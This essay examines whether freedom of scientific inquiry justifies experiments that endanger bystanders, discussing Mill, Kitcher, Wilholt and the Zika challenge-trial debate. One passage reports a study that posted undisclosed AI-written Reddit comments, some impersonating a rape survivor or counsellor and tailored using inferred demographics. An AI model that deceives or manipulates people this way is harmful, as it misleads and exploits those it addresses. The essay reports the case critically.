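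The fourth premise is false as it stands. A father has a duty to feed his children, but a shopkeeper may still stop him from robbing the shop to do so. Gosepath thinks there is a consensus that the worthy end of finding the truth does not justify every means of research, especially means that violate moral rights. He finds it controversial whether there could ever be moral reasons to reject a proposition that science has established. Endangering the neighbours concerns the means of research, so even someone who thinks that morality must never interfere with scientific conclusions can accept a ban on a dangerous way of reaching them.

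The duty to seek significant truths also doesn't seem to require any particular experiment. If it did, Berg would have failed in his duty when he gave up the SV40 experiment, and hardly anyone thinks he did. He had plenty of other significant questions to work on. Because scientists can choose which significant truths to seek, a ban on one experiment will rarely stop them from fulfilling the duty.

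Some scientists have held a looser version, on which their job is to find things out and somebody else's is to worry about the consequences. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Douglas compares this division of labour with the law, where a lawyer may argue only for her client because other people make sure that the system as a whole produces just verdicts. He objects that the arrangement works only if the others do their part, and he doubts that the bodies governing science do. For hazardous experiments, the comparison counts against freedom from interference, because a scientist who leaves the dangers to others needs somebody who can assess them and stop the work.

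### A right that can give way

A right can matter in itself and still give way when enough is at stake, so defenders of research freedom don't have to claim that it outweighs every other consideration. Freedom of movement matters in itself, for example, yet a health authority may quarantine a man with a deadly infection. The authority owes him a good reason and should not keep him any longer than necessary.

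Evans and colleagues defend scientific autonomy as valuable in itself, mainly against censorship of research that others could misuse. They reject absolute protection, but also a simple cost-benefit test that would let a regulator suppress research whenever its expected harm exceeded its expected benefit. Repressive governments routinely cite danger when they silence people. Even well-meaning regulators have bad incentives, because people blame them when research goes badly but don't credit them for benefits that arrive much later. Scientists who cannot predict regulators' decisions will also avoid projects that only might look dangerous. Giving autonomy extra weight in the calculation would not help much if regulators could decide case by case how much weight to give it.

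Their alternative borrows from strict scrutiny, which American courts apply to restrictions on the content of speech. A regulator could impose the more intrusive restrictions only to serve a compelling social interest, such as preventing a serious pandemic. Each restriction would have to be narrowly tailored to that interest and be the least restrictive means available. Milder restrictions would face an easier test.

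A milder measure is to delay publication. In a 2014 case, researchers who had found a new strain of botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin agreed to withhold its genetic sequence until one was available. They published the sequence in June 2015, after an existing antitoxin turned out to work. The same approach applies to experiments, where a delay until there is a vaccine may make a permanent ban unnecessary.

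If freedom of inquiry is valuable in itself, the state needs a reason to restrict even research that will produce nothing useful. Suppose a hobbyist crosses harmless mosses in his shed and will never discover anything of interest. If his freedom were worth only what it produced, an official could stop him on a whim and nothing would be lost. The intrinsic value of inquiry also means that a scientist whom the state rightly stops loses something that matters, so the state should let her resume when the danger has passed.

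But the defence doesn't show that anyone may run an experiment that seriously endangers strangers. It doesn't even identify the least restrictive means until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. A sealed laboratory restricts the researcher less than a ban does, but it leaves some chance of an escape. Only the ban removes that risk entirely, though the laboratory may be enough if a low risk is acceptable.

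The same argument applies to the bystander. Her safety matters in itself, and her right to it is not absolute either, so anyone who puts her at risk should have a strong reason and should choose the least dangerous way of getting the answer. Often both she and the researcher can get what they ask for, for example when better containment lets the work continue. When nobody knows how dangerous an experiment is, the outcome depends on whether the researcher must prove it safe or the bystander must prove it dangerous, as with modified crops in Germany. The intrinsic value of inquiry gives no reason to put the burden of proof on the bystander.

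## Freedom of inquiry justified by what it brings about

Many people who defend free inquiry by its results don't want officials to judge experiments one at a time and stop those whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefit. They think a society gains from a general practice of leaving inquirers alone, and would lose much of that gain if it kept making exceptions. They therefore need to show that the practice has to include experiments that endanger bystanders.

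### Mill on free discussion

The usual starting point is the second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty*. Kitcher (2001), in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, finds four arguments for free expression there:

1. People are fallible, so an opinion that they suppress may be true.
2. An opinion that is false as a whole may contain some truth that the accepted view lacks.
3. People who never hear their beliefs challenged come to hold them as prejudices, even if the beliefs are true.
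4. They may also lose sight of what the beliefs mean.

Mill's last two arguments have little to do with experiments, since people keep a belief alive by arguing about it. The argument from fallibility is more promising. If virologists wrongly believe that a certain bird virus cannot spread through the air, they may argue for years without finding the mistake, and an experiment might reveal it in months. Mill held that people correct their errors "by discussion and experience" (quoted in Eigi 2012, *Two Millian Arguments*). But a reason to test beliefs isn't by itself a reason to test them dangerously. The virologists can also be wrong about their own laboratory, so if they are sure that nothing can escape from it, the same argument gives them a reason to listen to people who disagree.

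Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks that the arguments don't reach science directly. He sees the long debates about religious freedom behind *On Liberty*, and he takes its subject to be the opinions by which people decide what to live for. For Mill, real freedom consists in "pursuing our own good in our own way" without preventing other people from pursuing theirs. On this reading, free discussion matters because people need to test the beliefs that shape their plans. A man who is thinking of entering a monastery should be able to hear the case against it, but it doesn't follow that physicists must be free to run any experiment they like. (Scholars disagree about Mill's intentions. Eigi notes that Alan Ryan also thinks the argument was not primarily about scientific ideas, while Helen Longino thinks Mill meant to include science.)

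If the freedom to choose and pursue one's own good matters most, some research might be objectionable even on Mill's principles, because it could take that freedom away from certain people.

### Kitcher's argument against some research

In the mid-1970s a group of scholars attacked the biologist E. O. Wilson's book *Sociobiology*. They took Wilson to be claiming that human nature makes present sex roles and social inequality inevitable. Wilson replied that they had misread him, and he accused them of a vigilantism that diminished the spirit of free inquiry. The critics quickly denied wanting political limits on research. Kitcher works out the argument they could have given for such limits.

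He imagines a society in which one group lives much worse than everyone else, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally inferior. Hardly anyone says so in public now, but traces of the belief remain. Scientists propose to study whether people with a characteristic C, which marks the group, are naturally less suited to a desirable role R. Kitcher argues that nobody should pursue this research if five conditions hold:

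- (a) If people take the evidence to support the hypothesis, their attitudes will partly go back to what they were. If they take it to count against the hypothesis, the remaining prejudice will hardly shrink.
- (b) If the old belief spreads again, the group's lives will get worse, as governments withdraw social programmes and people express their contempt openly. Unless the prejudice shrinks, the research will bring the group no notable improvement.
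- (c) People will typically give the hypothesis a higher probability than the most reliable methods would.
- (d) The evidence will very probably be indecisive, so that reliable methods would give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.5.
- (e) The bias is so strong that most people will take such evidence to make the hypothesis almost certain.

An invented example shows how much the gap between 0.5 and near certainty matters. Suppose the study has a 90 per cent chance of being indecisive, a 5 per cent chance of clearly supporting the hypothesis and a 5 per cent chance of clearly refuting it. A revival of the old belief would reduce the group's well-being by 10 units, and a refutation would not increase it, because of condition (a). The group's expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units if people read the evidence correctly, since an indecisive result then changes nothing, but 0.95 × 10 = 9.5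 units if they treat an indecisive result as proof. The study and the facts about C are the same in both cases, so the extra 9 units come entirely from the public's misreading.

The argument also needs the moral premise that people shouldn't undertake projects they can expect to make the worst-off worse off. Kitcher strongly suspects that some research on sex, race and ability meets all five conditions. He admits that establishing (a) and (b) would take detailed sociological work. He is more confident about (c), (d) and (e) because researchers since the nineteenth century have repeatedly claimed to find a scientific basis for inequality, and their claims were widely accepted until somebody showed that the evidence did not support them.

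Wilson's complaint suggests that a society that gives up one study because of its effects will go on to give up valuable ones. Kitcher replies that scientists could make it a rule to abandon an inquiry only when it would clearly do harm, and to continue when in doubt. He compares this to keeping promises except when breaking one would clearly do more good.

Another objection is that Galileo's opponents could have used the same argument against him. Kitcher answers that Galileo and Darwin contradicted what nearly everyone around them believed, so people were biased against their conclusions, and condition (c) did not hold. Someone who claims to have found natural inequality between races may well contradict most academics, but plenty of voters and officials are privately inclined to agree with him.

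A defender might instead insist that scientists have a right to inquire, whatever happens to the disadvantaged. Kitcher replies that respecting a right burdens other people, and that a society should distribute those burdens fairly. He concludes that there can be no right to free inquiry where it would unfairly add to the burdens of people already disadvantaged. He gives the same answer to those who value free inquiry because it helps people deliberate about their lives. If that freedom is so important, he argues, everyone should get a fair share of it, and some research leaves the worst-off with less. He compares such research to hate speech, which can drive its victims out of a discussion.

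Even so, Kitcher opposes a ban. He thinks if a government prohibited research on race and IQ, people would conclude that it was hiding an unpleasant truth, and the researchers could pose as heirs of Galileo. Withdrawing public money would probably have the same effect. He doesn't expect much from scientists' consciences either, since those drawn to the research will find reasons to think the argument doesn't apply to them. This leaves him with no good way to enforce his moral conclusion, and he suggests studying when open debate works and what makes it fail.

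### From harmful beliefs to physical hazards

The harm in Kitcher's cases comes from what people believe. If researchers studied C and never shared their results, the group would be no worse off, whereas a virus that leaks from a laboratory infects people who have never heard of the research. His closest example of a physical hazard is a fanciful one early in the book, in which scientists discover that certain foods, cooked in the right combination, would explode with far more force than the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks that even people who want science free of moral judgement might agree to stop there. Here too, the danger comes from someone learning the recipe.

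Any conclusion about physical hazards is therefore an inference from his argument, which he did not draw himself. His reply about rights seems to carry over. If a society must distribute the price of a right fairly, it shouldn't matter whether people pay in lost respect or in infections. The physical case is simpler in one way, because (c) to (e) are no longer needed. A virus can spread without anybody misreading the evidence. On the other hand, Kitcher's argument protects people who are already badly off, and the people living near a laboratory may be rich. They can rely only on his more general point about fairness. (A leak could still hurt poor people most, since they often have less access to doctors and can't afford to stay home from work.)

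Giving free inquiry the benefit of the doubt is harder to accept when an experiment could endanger bystanders. If scientists are unsure whether a new organism is dangerous, this rule lets them go ahead, and bystanders bear the risk until somebody finds out. Kitcher could accept the rule because misleading research on C does its damage through public debate, where other people can at least argue back.

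His argument against bans does not seem to apply to experiments that endanger third parties. A ban on research into race and IQ may strengthen the prejudice that worried its supporters. A ban on making a dangerous virus might also start rumours, but rumours would not spread the disease, and the virus could not escape if nobody made it. Such a ban could fail in other ways, for example if the work moved to a country with worse laboratories or continued in secret.

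Aikin and Talisse, who find Kitcher's proposal inadequate, raised a related objection to voluntary restraint. According to Eigi, they argued in 2007 that conscientious researchers who abstain from studying race and sex differences leave the subject to people who think the inequalities are fair. Kitcher replied that in some cases nobody else would do the research, and that in others conscientious scientists could expose its fallacies. Only the first part of this reply applies to research on a dangerous virus, because criticism cannot contain a virus that has escaped. If careful laboratories abstain and careless ones continue, the danger may fall very little. This is a reason to prefer an enforceable rule to a moral appeal when the hazard is physical.

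### Two critics who disagree about restrictions

Eigi thinks the problem Kitcher describes calls for more criticism rather than restrictions on the research. She relies on Longino, another philosopher of science, who holds that scientists connect data to hypotheses through background assumptions that they often don't notice. Suppose a researcher finds that two groups differ in their average test scores. The finding supports a claim about natural ability only if he assumes that such scores depend directly on people's biology. Researchers who share this assumption may never question it, so a scientific community needs members who don't share it.

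Longino sets four conditions for a community to produce knowledge. The community must have recognised public places for criticism, share standards for judging it, respond to it, and treat its members as equals in intellectual authority. A research programme falls short to the extent that its researchers ignore relevant criticism, and others may then refuse to accept its claims as knowledge. Eigi gives the example of primatology, where most researchers were once men and concentrated on aggression between males. When women entered the field, they studied a wider range of behaviour and proposed new hypotheses. Eigi concedes that an assumption may escape criticism if everyone in a community shares it.

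This would probably improve the science, but it is less clear whether it would protect the disadvantaged group. Condition (e) is about what most members of society believe, and newspapers and politicians may go on repeating a claim that scientists refuse to accept.

Criticism of a hazardous experiment needs to come early, because after an accident it can correct the published conclusions but not undo the infections. It may do a great deal before the experiment, as Robert Pollack's telephone call about the SV40 work did. Longino's conditions would also be useful for judging claims about safety. Under them, a laboratory would need a place to raise objections and a practice of answering them, and it couldn't dismiss a technician's objection because of her rank.

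Victor (2013) argues in *Scientific Research and Human Rights* that Kitcher should have accepted explicit limits. As she describes his position, a ban would be unnecessary if everyone accepted moral equality, and will look illegitimate if they don't. She reads him as relying instead on standards that scientists set for themselves. She objects that people who see a ban as a cover-up can say the same of these standards, and that some scientists will ignore them. If both arouse suspicion, she argues, the explicit limit is better because it at least protects the people at risk.

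Kitcher had partly anticipated this. He doubted that scientists would restrain themselves, and he admitted that even publishing an argument like his might be counterproductive. Victor's objection also assumes that informal standards would arouse about as much suspicion as a ban, but a law that threatens researchers with penalties would probably attract more attention than a professional guideline. She is more convincing when she denies that limits would cripple science. Strict rules for smallpox research hardly affect theoretical physics, and American biomedical science has thrived under increasing regulation.

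One of Victor's examples is the H5N1 bird flu research. The researchers didn't intend to help anyone make a weapon, but she thinks this misuse was foreseeable, and that Mill's harm principle might justify limiting such work even when the researchers mean well. Her case for legal limits seems stronger here than for research on race, because a ban on making a virus doesn't reinforce a prejudice.

She also proposes borrowing the doctrine of disparate impact from American employment law. Under it, a hiring rule that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful, even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless the employer shows that the business needs the rule. Victor would hold scientists to similar standards. If these standards were applied to physical hazards, a university that put its most dangerous laboratory in a poor minority district might have to show why the work had to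 be there. That would help the district, but not people facing a risk that falls equally on everyone.

### Variety of methods and independence from government

In 2010 Wilholt set out two instrumental arguments for scientific freedom, neither of which depends on what Mill meant. The epistemological argument, as Wilholt (2012) summarises it, is that people are fallible and find out only afterwards which research approaches were the most promising, so a society does well to support many different ones, including unorthodox ones. The best way to get variety and creativity is to leave researchers free. Wilholt quotes an early version by the jurist Nicolas Gundling, who compared the search for truth to climbing a peak surrounded by rocks and bushes, and said that nobody would reach the top if people trampled or chased away everyone who stumbled.

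Wilholt points out several limits to this argument. It supports the freedom of individual researchers and teams, but not the independence of science as a whole from all outside interference. It works best for the choice of methods. Moderate limits on topics seem compatible with it, since researchers in industry often do innovative work on topics that someone else has chosen. The freedom can never be worth more to a society than the knowledge it helps to find, though Wilholt counts a better understanding of the world and the pleasure of knowing as part of that knowledge's value.

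The argument for freedom to choose methods is an argument for variety across a whole field, and a field can lose one method and still have many others, so the argument does not necessarily protect a dangerous method. Suppose ten teams attack a problem by different methods, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If a government stops one of the teams because its method is dangerous, the chance falls to about 61 per cent. If the dangerous method had a 50 per cent chance of success and the other nine had 10 per cent each, stopping it would lower the overall chance from about 81 per cent to 61 per cent. Society would lose much more in the second case, so a regulator should know how the dangerous method's chance of success compares with that of the others.

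Gundling's comparison also fits hazardous work less well. His climbers stumble and hurt themselves, and others can learn from the mistake, but a laboratory accident may hurt people who took no part in the research. The argument for tolerating mistakes assumes that a society can survive and correct them. It can do so with most false theories, but perhaps not with a pandemic.

The value of the knowledge is also hard to estimate. *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the Carnegie Council's review of Kitcher's book, quotes his remark that "we know remarkably little" about how inquiry affects the quality of our lives. If he is right, nobody can simply assume a large benefit and weigh it against a specific danger.

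According to the political argument, citizens can't form preferences that properly reflect their interests and values unless they know the relevant facts, many of which now come from science. If a government could steer research towards convenient results, or suppress inconvenient ones, it would undermine the democratic process that gives it its authority. Wilholt traces the idea to the mathematician Condorcet, who said in 1792 that no public power should have the authority to prevent the development of new truths that contradict its policies or interests. Wilholt extends it to other actors about as powerful as governments, and describes the result as a separation of powers between the state and the processes that settle what scientists investigate.

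Like Ram's test, this argument is strong against rules meant to suppress findings and weak against ordinary safety rules. Bystanders can also use it to demand reliable knowledge of a laboratory's dangers. People who live nearby need that knowledge to vote or campaign sensibly, and they won't get it if the only experts work for the laboratory or for a ministry that wants the project to succeed.

### Inquiry as a right of citizens

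In 2009, the political theorist Mark Brown and David Guston developed another democratic account of the right to research. The more common, liberal view treats this right as protecting individuals from interference by government and society. Brown and Guston prefer a republican view, which treats rights as claims to membership in a civic community. On this view, all citizens should have a general right to inquire, because a democracy needs people who can look into things for themselves. But in *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, Brown distinguishes inquiry in general from scientific research, which is one form of it. He thinks the general right gives no "blanket protection" to all research, and that having a right to research doesn't show that any given project is worth pursuing.

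A citizen who requests government records about a local factory is plainly using the general right, and so is a schoolteacher who tests the water in a stream and publishes her figures. A company that wants to release a new organism into the stream is asking for something different, and on this view it should have to explain publicly why the community ought to accept the release. Brown thinks scientists would strengthen their claims by joining such a debate.

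Wolff (2026), in *What could a human right to participate in science be?*, also treats science as a practice from which people can be shut out. Someone with the talent and motivation to do science who cannot get in loses a way of flourishing and of contributing to other people's lives. Wolff is mainly concerned with the exclusion of women, minorities and indigenous experts. A right to take part in science, on these grounds, is a right to join the practice on fair terms, and it doesn't settle which experiments members may run. He models the way such rights create duties on the human right to health, under which each person has a duty not to harm the health of others. A scientist would presumably have this duty as well.

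If research is left to public debate, a majority may reject harmless work because it finds the subject distasteful. Brown and Guston's general right offers some protection, but it is unclear how much once the inquiry becomes an experiment. A majority may also approve a dangerous project because the danger falls on somebody else. Treating bystanders as fellow citizens gives them a say in the decision, though they can still be outvoted.

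### A dangerous virus under each account

Suppose a university team plans to make a bird flu virus that spreads through the air between mammals. The team hopes to learn which mutations public health agencies should look for in wild birds. The laboratory is near a town, and an escape could start a pandemic.

Mill's four arguments support the team's freedom to claim that the wild virus might become airborne, and its critics' freedom to call the project reckless. They don't justify making the virus, and the harm principle would allow a government to intervene. On Kitcher's account, people should also ask who would benefit from better monitoring of wild birds. If the monitoring mainly helped countries that can afford to make vaccines quickly, while an escape would kill people everywhere, that distribution of benefits and risks would be hard to defend.

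Under Wilholt's epistemological argument, the answer depends on the alternatives. The team might learn nearly as much from samples of wild viruses, or from viral proteins that cannot reproduce on their own, in which case a ban would mean losing little knowledge. If the team could answer the question only by using the live virus, the loss would be real, but no greater than the value of knowing which mutations to look for. His political argument would support the team if officials stopped the work to protect the poultry industry from bad news, but not if they stopped it because the laboratory's air filters were inadequate.

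On the republican account, the team would have to defend the project in public, and the people of the town could question it as equals. But most of the people at risk from the virus live in other countries. They are not members of the community that decides, so even a fair national debate would leave them without a say.

The team might still be able to show that better monitoring would probably save more people than an escape would kill, which is a serious argument in its favour on any instrumental account. But the people saved would not necessarily be the same people an escape would kill. A woman living next to the laboratory could accept the team's estimate and still ask why a benefit to others entitles the team to endanger her without her consent.

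## Consent and the people outside the study

People can refuse to take part in a study, however many lives the research might save, but research ethics gives bystanders no equivalent veto.

### How subjects gained a veto

In its 1947 judgment of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, an American tribunal at Nuremberg set out ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. Others limit what researchers may do even to people who consent. One of these requires that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017) notes that the Code also rules out experiments that researchers have reason to think will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where the physicians also serve as subjects.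 A physician who shares the danger may be more careful, but he can still infect his family.

American researchers continued much as before. In 1966 the anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher described 22 studies whose subjects did not fully know the risks or did not know they were in an experiment. Beecher wanted researchers to reform themselves before outsiders restricted them.

Hans Jonas gave the subject's veto a philosophical basis in his 1969 essay on human experiments. According to Palmieri, in *Treating the Body as a Thing*, Jonas thought the main wrong was turning a person into a thing, a sample that stands for other bodies, rather than using him as a means, which people do to one another in all sorts of ways. In his view, permission alone does not put this right, because the subject has to make the purpose of the research his own. Jonas therefore wanted researchers to recruit first among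 healthy, educated and highly motivated people. He knew this would slow medicine down, but he called progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", and thought our descendants could not complain if nobody had conquered arthritis by their time.

Some of this does not apply to bystanders. A man who catches a virus from a volunteer is not being used as a sample, but he also cannot adopt the researchers' purpose if he has never heard of it. Jonas's remark about progress applies to him more directly, since a scientist who pursues an optional goal cannot say that she had to endanger him. This is easier to accept for research on arthritis than for research on an epidemic that is harming newborn children, because the people harmed by a delay have not consented to it either.

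A national commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report based the protection of subjects on respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and increasing benefit) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. In 1991, federal agencies adopted shared regulations called the Common Rule. The Common Rule requires an institutional review board, usually a committee at the researcher's institution, to approve most federally supported research on human subjects before it begins. Some critics regard this requirement as censorship.

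### What a review board has to count

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains identifiable private information, or obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with that person. Someone outside a study who is accidentally injured by it usually does not meet this definition.

Section 46.111(a)(2) of the US federal regulations, available in the eCFR, requires that "risks to subjects" be reasonable in relation to any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge that researchers can reasonably expect to gain. The value of that knowledge to people outside the study therefore counts in the study's favour, but the provision does not mention risks to them. If a vaccine trial might save thousands of people outside it and infect three, a review board can count the lives saved, but the provision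 does not tell it to weigh the three infections.

The same provision says that boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), from the US health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), records bioethicist Seema Shah telling a 2021 government workshop that some people take this to exclude risks to third parties. That reading seems wrong, because a volunteer can infect his wife whether or not anyone applies the results. The provision stops a board from rejecting a study because of what politicians might do with its findings. The board may still consider the risk to the volunteer's wife, though it has no clear duty to do so. Shah found that the Common Rule addresses risks to third parties only for fetuses and breastfeeding infants.

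The gap affects more than infectious diseases. OHRP's director, Jerry Menikoff, gave the example of researchers who treat one organ in a dead donor's body and may affect others, which then go to patients who never agreed to any research. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* describes participants' wearable sensors that also record the people around them, whom researchers call "by-catch". At the workshop, the bioethicist Nir Eyal mentioned a much larger case, the nuclear tests in French Polynesia, which exposed nearly 125,000 residents to excessive radiation although none of them were research subjects.

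### Unasked subjects and unasked bystanders

Researchers sometimes also fail to ask their own subjects for consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The team wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were and did not tell the users. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and for some comments the team first used a model to guess the recipient's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After protests, the team decided not to publish its results.

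The users who answered these comments were subjects, because the team interacted with them and recorded whether they changed their minds. Someone who read a false story about rape without replying was closer to a bystander. The Common Rule, which did not govern this Swiss study, lets researchers do without subjects' consent only if, among other things, the risk is no more than minimal, roughly what people face in daily life. A board applying the rule could at least have argued about whether invented trauma stories met that test. The rule has no such test for a person whom a volunteer infects, or whom an AI system harms by accident while its developers are testing it.

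In *Using, risking, and consent*, Walen (2020) thinks this difference in treatment has a moral basis. Researchers use subjects as a means of getting results, so they normally need the subjects' consent. Walen argues that because researchers do not use bystanders, it is easier to justify going ahead without the bystanders' consent. Researchers must accept the delay if too few people volunteer, but it may be reasonable to overrule the neighbours if too many of them object.

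The difference between subjects and bystanders is real, since the Reddit experiment would have been pointless without its users. This explains why subjects may refuse, but it does little to settle how much danger a bystander has to accept. Subjects also get a warning and medical monitoring, which bystanders usually do not. Shah thinks harm to third parties may be at least as worrying as harm to participants, partly because third parties often cannot see it coming.

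### The Zika trial

In 2016 researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to study a vaccine. Most infected adults have no symptoms, but infection during pregnancy can severely damage the fetus's brain. The two US agencies that received the proposal asked an independent panel, which Shah chaired, whether such a trial could be ethical.

The panel thought the known risks to volunteers were comparable to those of early drug trials in healthy people, although much remained uncertain. The most serious known risk was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. It seemed to follow about 1.1 to 2.3 of every 10,000 infections. Volunteers could hear about this risk and decide whether to take it.

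The sexual partners of volunteers infected with Zika in a trial might not get the chance to consent. Most trials that deliberately infect volunteers confine them for no more than 10 days, but researchers had found Zika in semen up to 93 days after infection, and one woman had caught it from her partner more than a month after he became infected. In a registry of infected pregnant women in the United States and its territories, 6 per cent of pregnancies led to birth defects, while a Brazilian study found 42 per cent. Mosquitoes might also spread the virus to the volunteers' neighbours, and an unexplained infection between a father and son in Utah suggested that it could spread by unknown routes.

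Shah and colleagues concluded that risks to third parties would be reasonable only if researchers could reduce them "to near-zero". In malaria and dengue studies, researchers do this by isolating volunteers until they test negative. For Zika, the panel suggested enrolling only women, because a male volunteer might infect a pregnant woman who knew nothing of the trial. A female volunteer could take a pregnancy test, use long-acting contraception and consent for herself. The panel was not sure that such precautions would be compatible with the scientific aims of the research, and the precautions depended on volunteers being honest about their sex lives.

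The panel also doubted that the trial would be useful enough. Ordinary field trials of vaccines were already being prepared, and their sponsors did not plan to wait for the proposed trial's results. In February 2017 the panel advised against a trial for the time being, but said one could be ethical if circumstances changed.

The investigators objected strongly. In *Researcher*, an interview in IRB Advisor, the vaccine scientist Anna Durbin pointed out that more than 40,000 travel-related cases had led to only about 40 cases of sexual transmission. That is 0.1 per cent, but it probably understates the risk, because only about one in five infected people have symptoms and the others would rarely seek a test. If the 40 known cases were a fifth of the true number, the rate would be 0.5 per cent. At that rate, two trials that each sent 100 infected volunteers straight home would, on average, infect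 one partner between them. Isolation would reduce the risk. It is hard to say whether the result counts as "near-zero", because the panel gave no number.

The New York Times' *Ethicists Call for More Scrutiny of 'Human-Challenge' Trials* (2018) reported that the investigators planned to use minimal doses, quarantine volunteers in a hospital unit and start with women only. By then Zika outbreaks had become sporadic. Two members of the panel, Franklin Miller and Anne Lyerly, acknowledged in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika* that sporadic outbreaks made field trials harder and could make a deliberate-infection trial more valuable. The trial was still on hold in 2018. Durbin's group at Johns Hopkins University later infected non-pregnant women in inpatient isolation and reported first results in 2023.

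The case for a trial improved because the expected benefit rose and the precautions became more specific, but nobody had obtained the consent of partners or neighbours in the meantime. The panel's approach therefore treats missing consent as something other conditions can make up for.

### Conditions in place of consent

The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman started writing about bystanders in 2005 while studying gene therapy, in which patients may shed the engineered viruses that carry the genes. He defines bystander risk as possible harm to identifiable people or groups that results directly from research activities, not from the knowledge the research produces. He argues that the Belmont Report's three principles apply to these people as much as to research subjects. David Resnik, who wrote on the subject with Richard Sharp in 2006, would also limit the duty to protect third parties to those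 who are identifiable, because he sees protecting everyone else as making public policy.

This limit is hard to defend. A patient who drives home still drowsy from an experimental anaesthetic may kill a stranger, and the stranger's death matters as much as a relative's. Shah rejected the limit at the workshop. A doctor who works on HIV studies agreed with her, citing two participants who had infected regular partners despite counselling. Casual partners would be in the same danger, he said, but researchers would be less likely to hear if they were infected.

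The proposals, taken together, offer six conditions in place of consent:

- The study must have social value. It should be likely to answer a question that matters for health, and no safer method should give the same answer.
- Researchers must minimise the risk, for example by isolating volunteers. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* reports that some malaria studies took place in cities without the mosquitoes that carry the disease.
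- There must be a ceiling on the risk that remains.
- The risks must not fall mainly on disadvantaged people while others get the benefits.
- People at risk should get notice where possible, so that they can protect themselves.
- There should be compensation for those whom the research injures.

The last condition is the least developed. The Zika panel wanted a system to compensate people for research injuries, and it seems natural for that system to cover bystanders, who receive neither the payment nor the information that volunteers get.

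The main dispute is over how much risk a study may impose on bystanders. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and bioethicist on the Zika panel, later pointed out that a near-zero standard protects bystanders better than subjects who take part under a waiver of consent, since those subjects may be exposed to minimal risk. She thought the limit for those subjects should also apply to bystanders. But she also considered the law of negligence, which allows people to impose reasonable risks on others. What is reasonable depends on the value of the activity, the alternatives and whether people can protect themselves. In 2020, guidance on deliberate infection with the COVID-19 virus dropped the near-zero requirement and called for risks to third parties to be minimised, reasonable in relation to the study's social value and below an upper limit.

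A general rule allowing research to impose only near-zero risks on bystanders seems too strict, given the risks people accept from traffic. But under negligence law, a researcher who took reasonable care owes an injured bystander nothing. If research may impose more than minimal risks, a no-fault liability rule like Germany's for genetically modified crops would be fairer.

A review board also has to consider the total risk to bystanders, not only the risk to each person. Suppose a study gives each bystander a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal infection. With 10 bystanders, the expected number of deaths is 0.00001. With a million, it is 1, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that somebody dies. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and lower than many risks of daily life, so a limit on individual risk would not distinguish between them.

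Somebody also has to enforce the conditions. Kimmelman would have review boards check only whether there is bystander risk, whether another body already manages it, and, if not, whether the researchers' plan is good enough. The philosopher Daniel Hausman asked in a 2007 article whether boards should address these risks at all. At present, Shah said, "no one is on the hook". Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues proposed a new approach in *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research* (2018). As UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* describes it, funding agencies would look out for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, or whose risks are contentious and whose social value depends heavily on circumstances. A panel drawn from a national pool of reviewers would then publish an opinion. This would make someone responsible for publicly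 funded studies, but a company that pays for its own trial would not need to apply to a funding agency.

### Whether a community can consent

Researchers might instead ask the bystanders for consent as a group. If each bystander had the same veto as a subject, a single refusal would stop the study. Steel argues that nobody can have such a general right to refuse risks. Suppose you must either drive, which slightly endangers a pedestrian, or stay at home, which slightly raises the chance that your floor will collapse on the neighbour below. The pedestrian and the neighbour cannot both have a veto.

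Steel finds it more plausible that a community should decide together, as it decides how people may drive and how strong floors must be. But a democratic community already does this by making laws, so he thinks researchers who obey the law have whatever community permission they need. Public meetings can improve that permission but aren't necessary for it.

This argument is strongest when legislators have considered the risk. The Common Rule contains almost nothing about bystanders, so compliance with it can hardly count as their agreement. Steel could reply that a legitimate government may also choose to leave a risk unregulated. But people cannot campaign against a danger that nobody has told them about. The comparison with driving also supports more protection than bystanders now have. Drivers do not need the consent of pedestrians, but they must have a licence, obey speed limits and,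 in most places, carry insurance.

Majority approval also cannot justify every risk to an individual. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher who spoke at the workshop, asks which risks a person should be able to veto, and suggests that these may include risks to control over one's own body. This question matters for the pregnant partner of a Zika volunteer. The researchers can find out who she is, the possible harm is grave, and a vote by her city would be a poor substitute for asking her. But asking her could reveal the volunteer's private information, and a veto would let her decide whether he may take part. It may be enough to require him to tell her, and to exclude him if he refuses.

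A community vote is more suitable when the risk is small and spread over many people, but someone must decide who belongs to the community. Steel discusses a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. Gay men outside the trial had an interest in it, but so did everyone else whom resistant bacteria might infect. He sees no natural way to limit the community to fewer than nearly all living and future people, and concludes that democratic states are the best representatives available.

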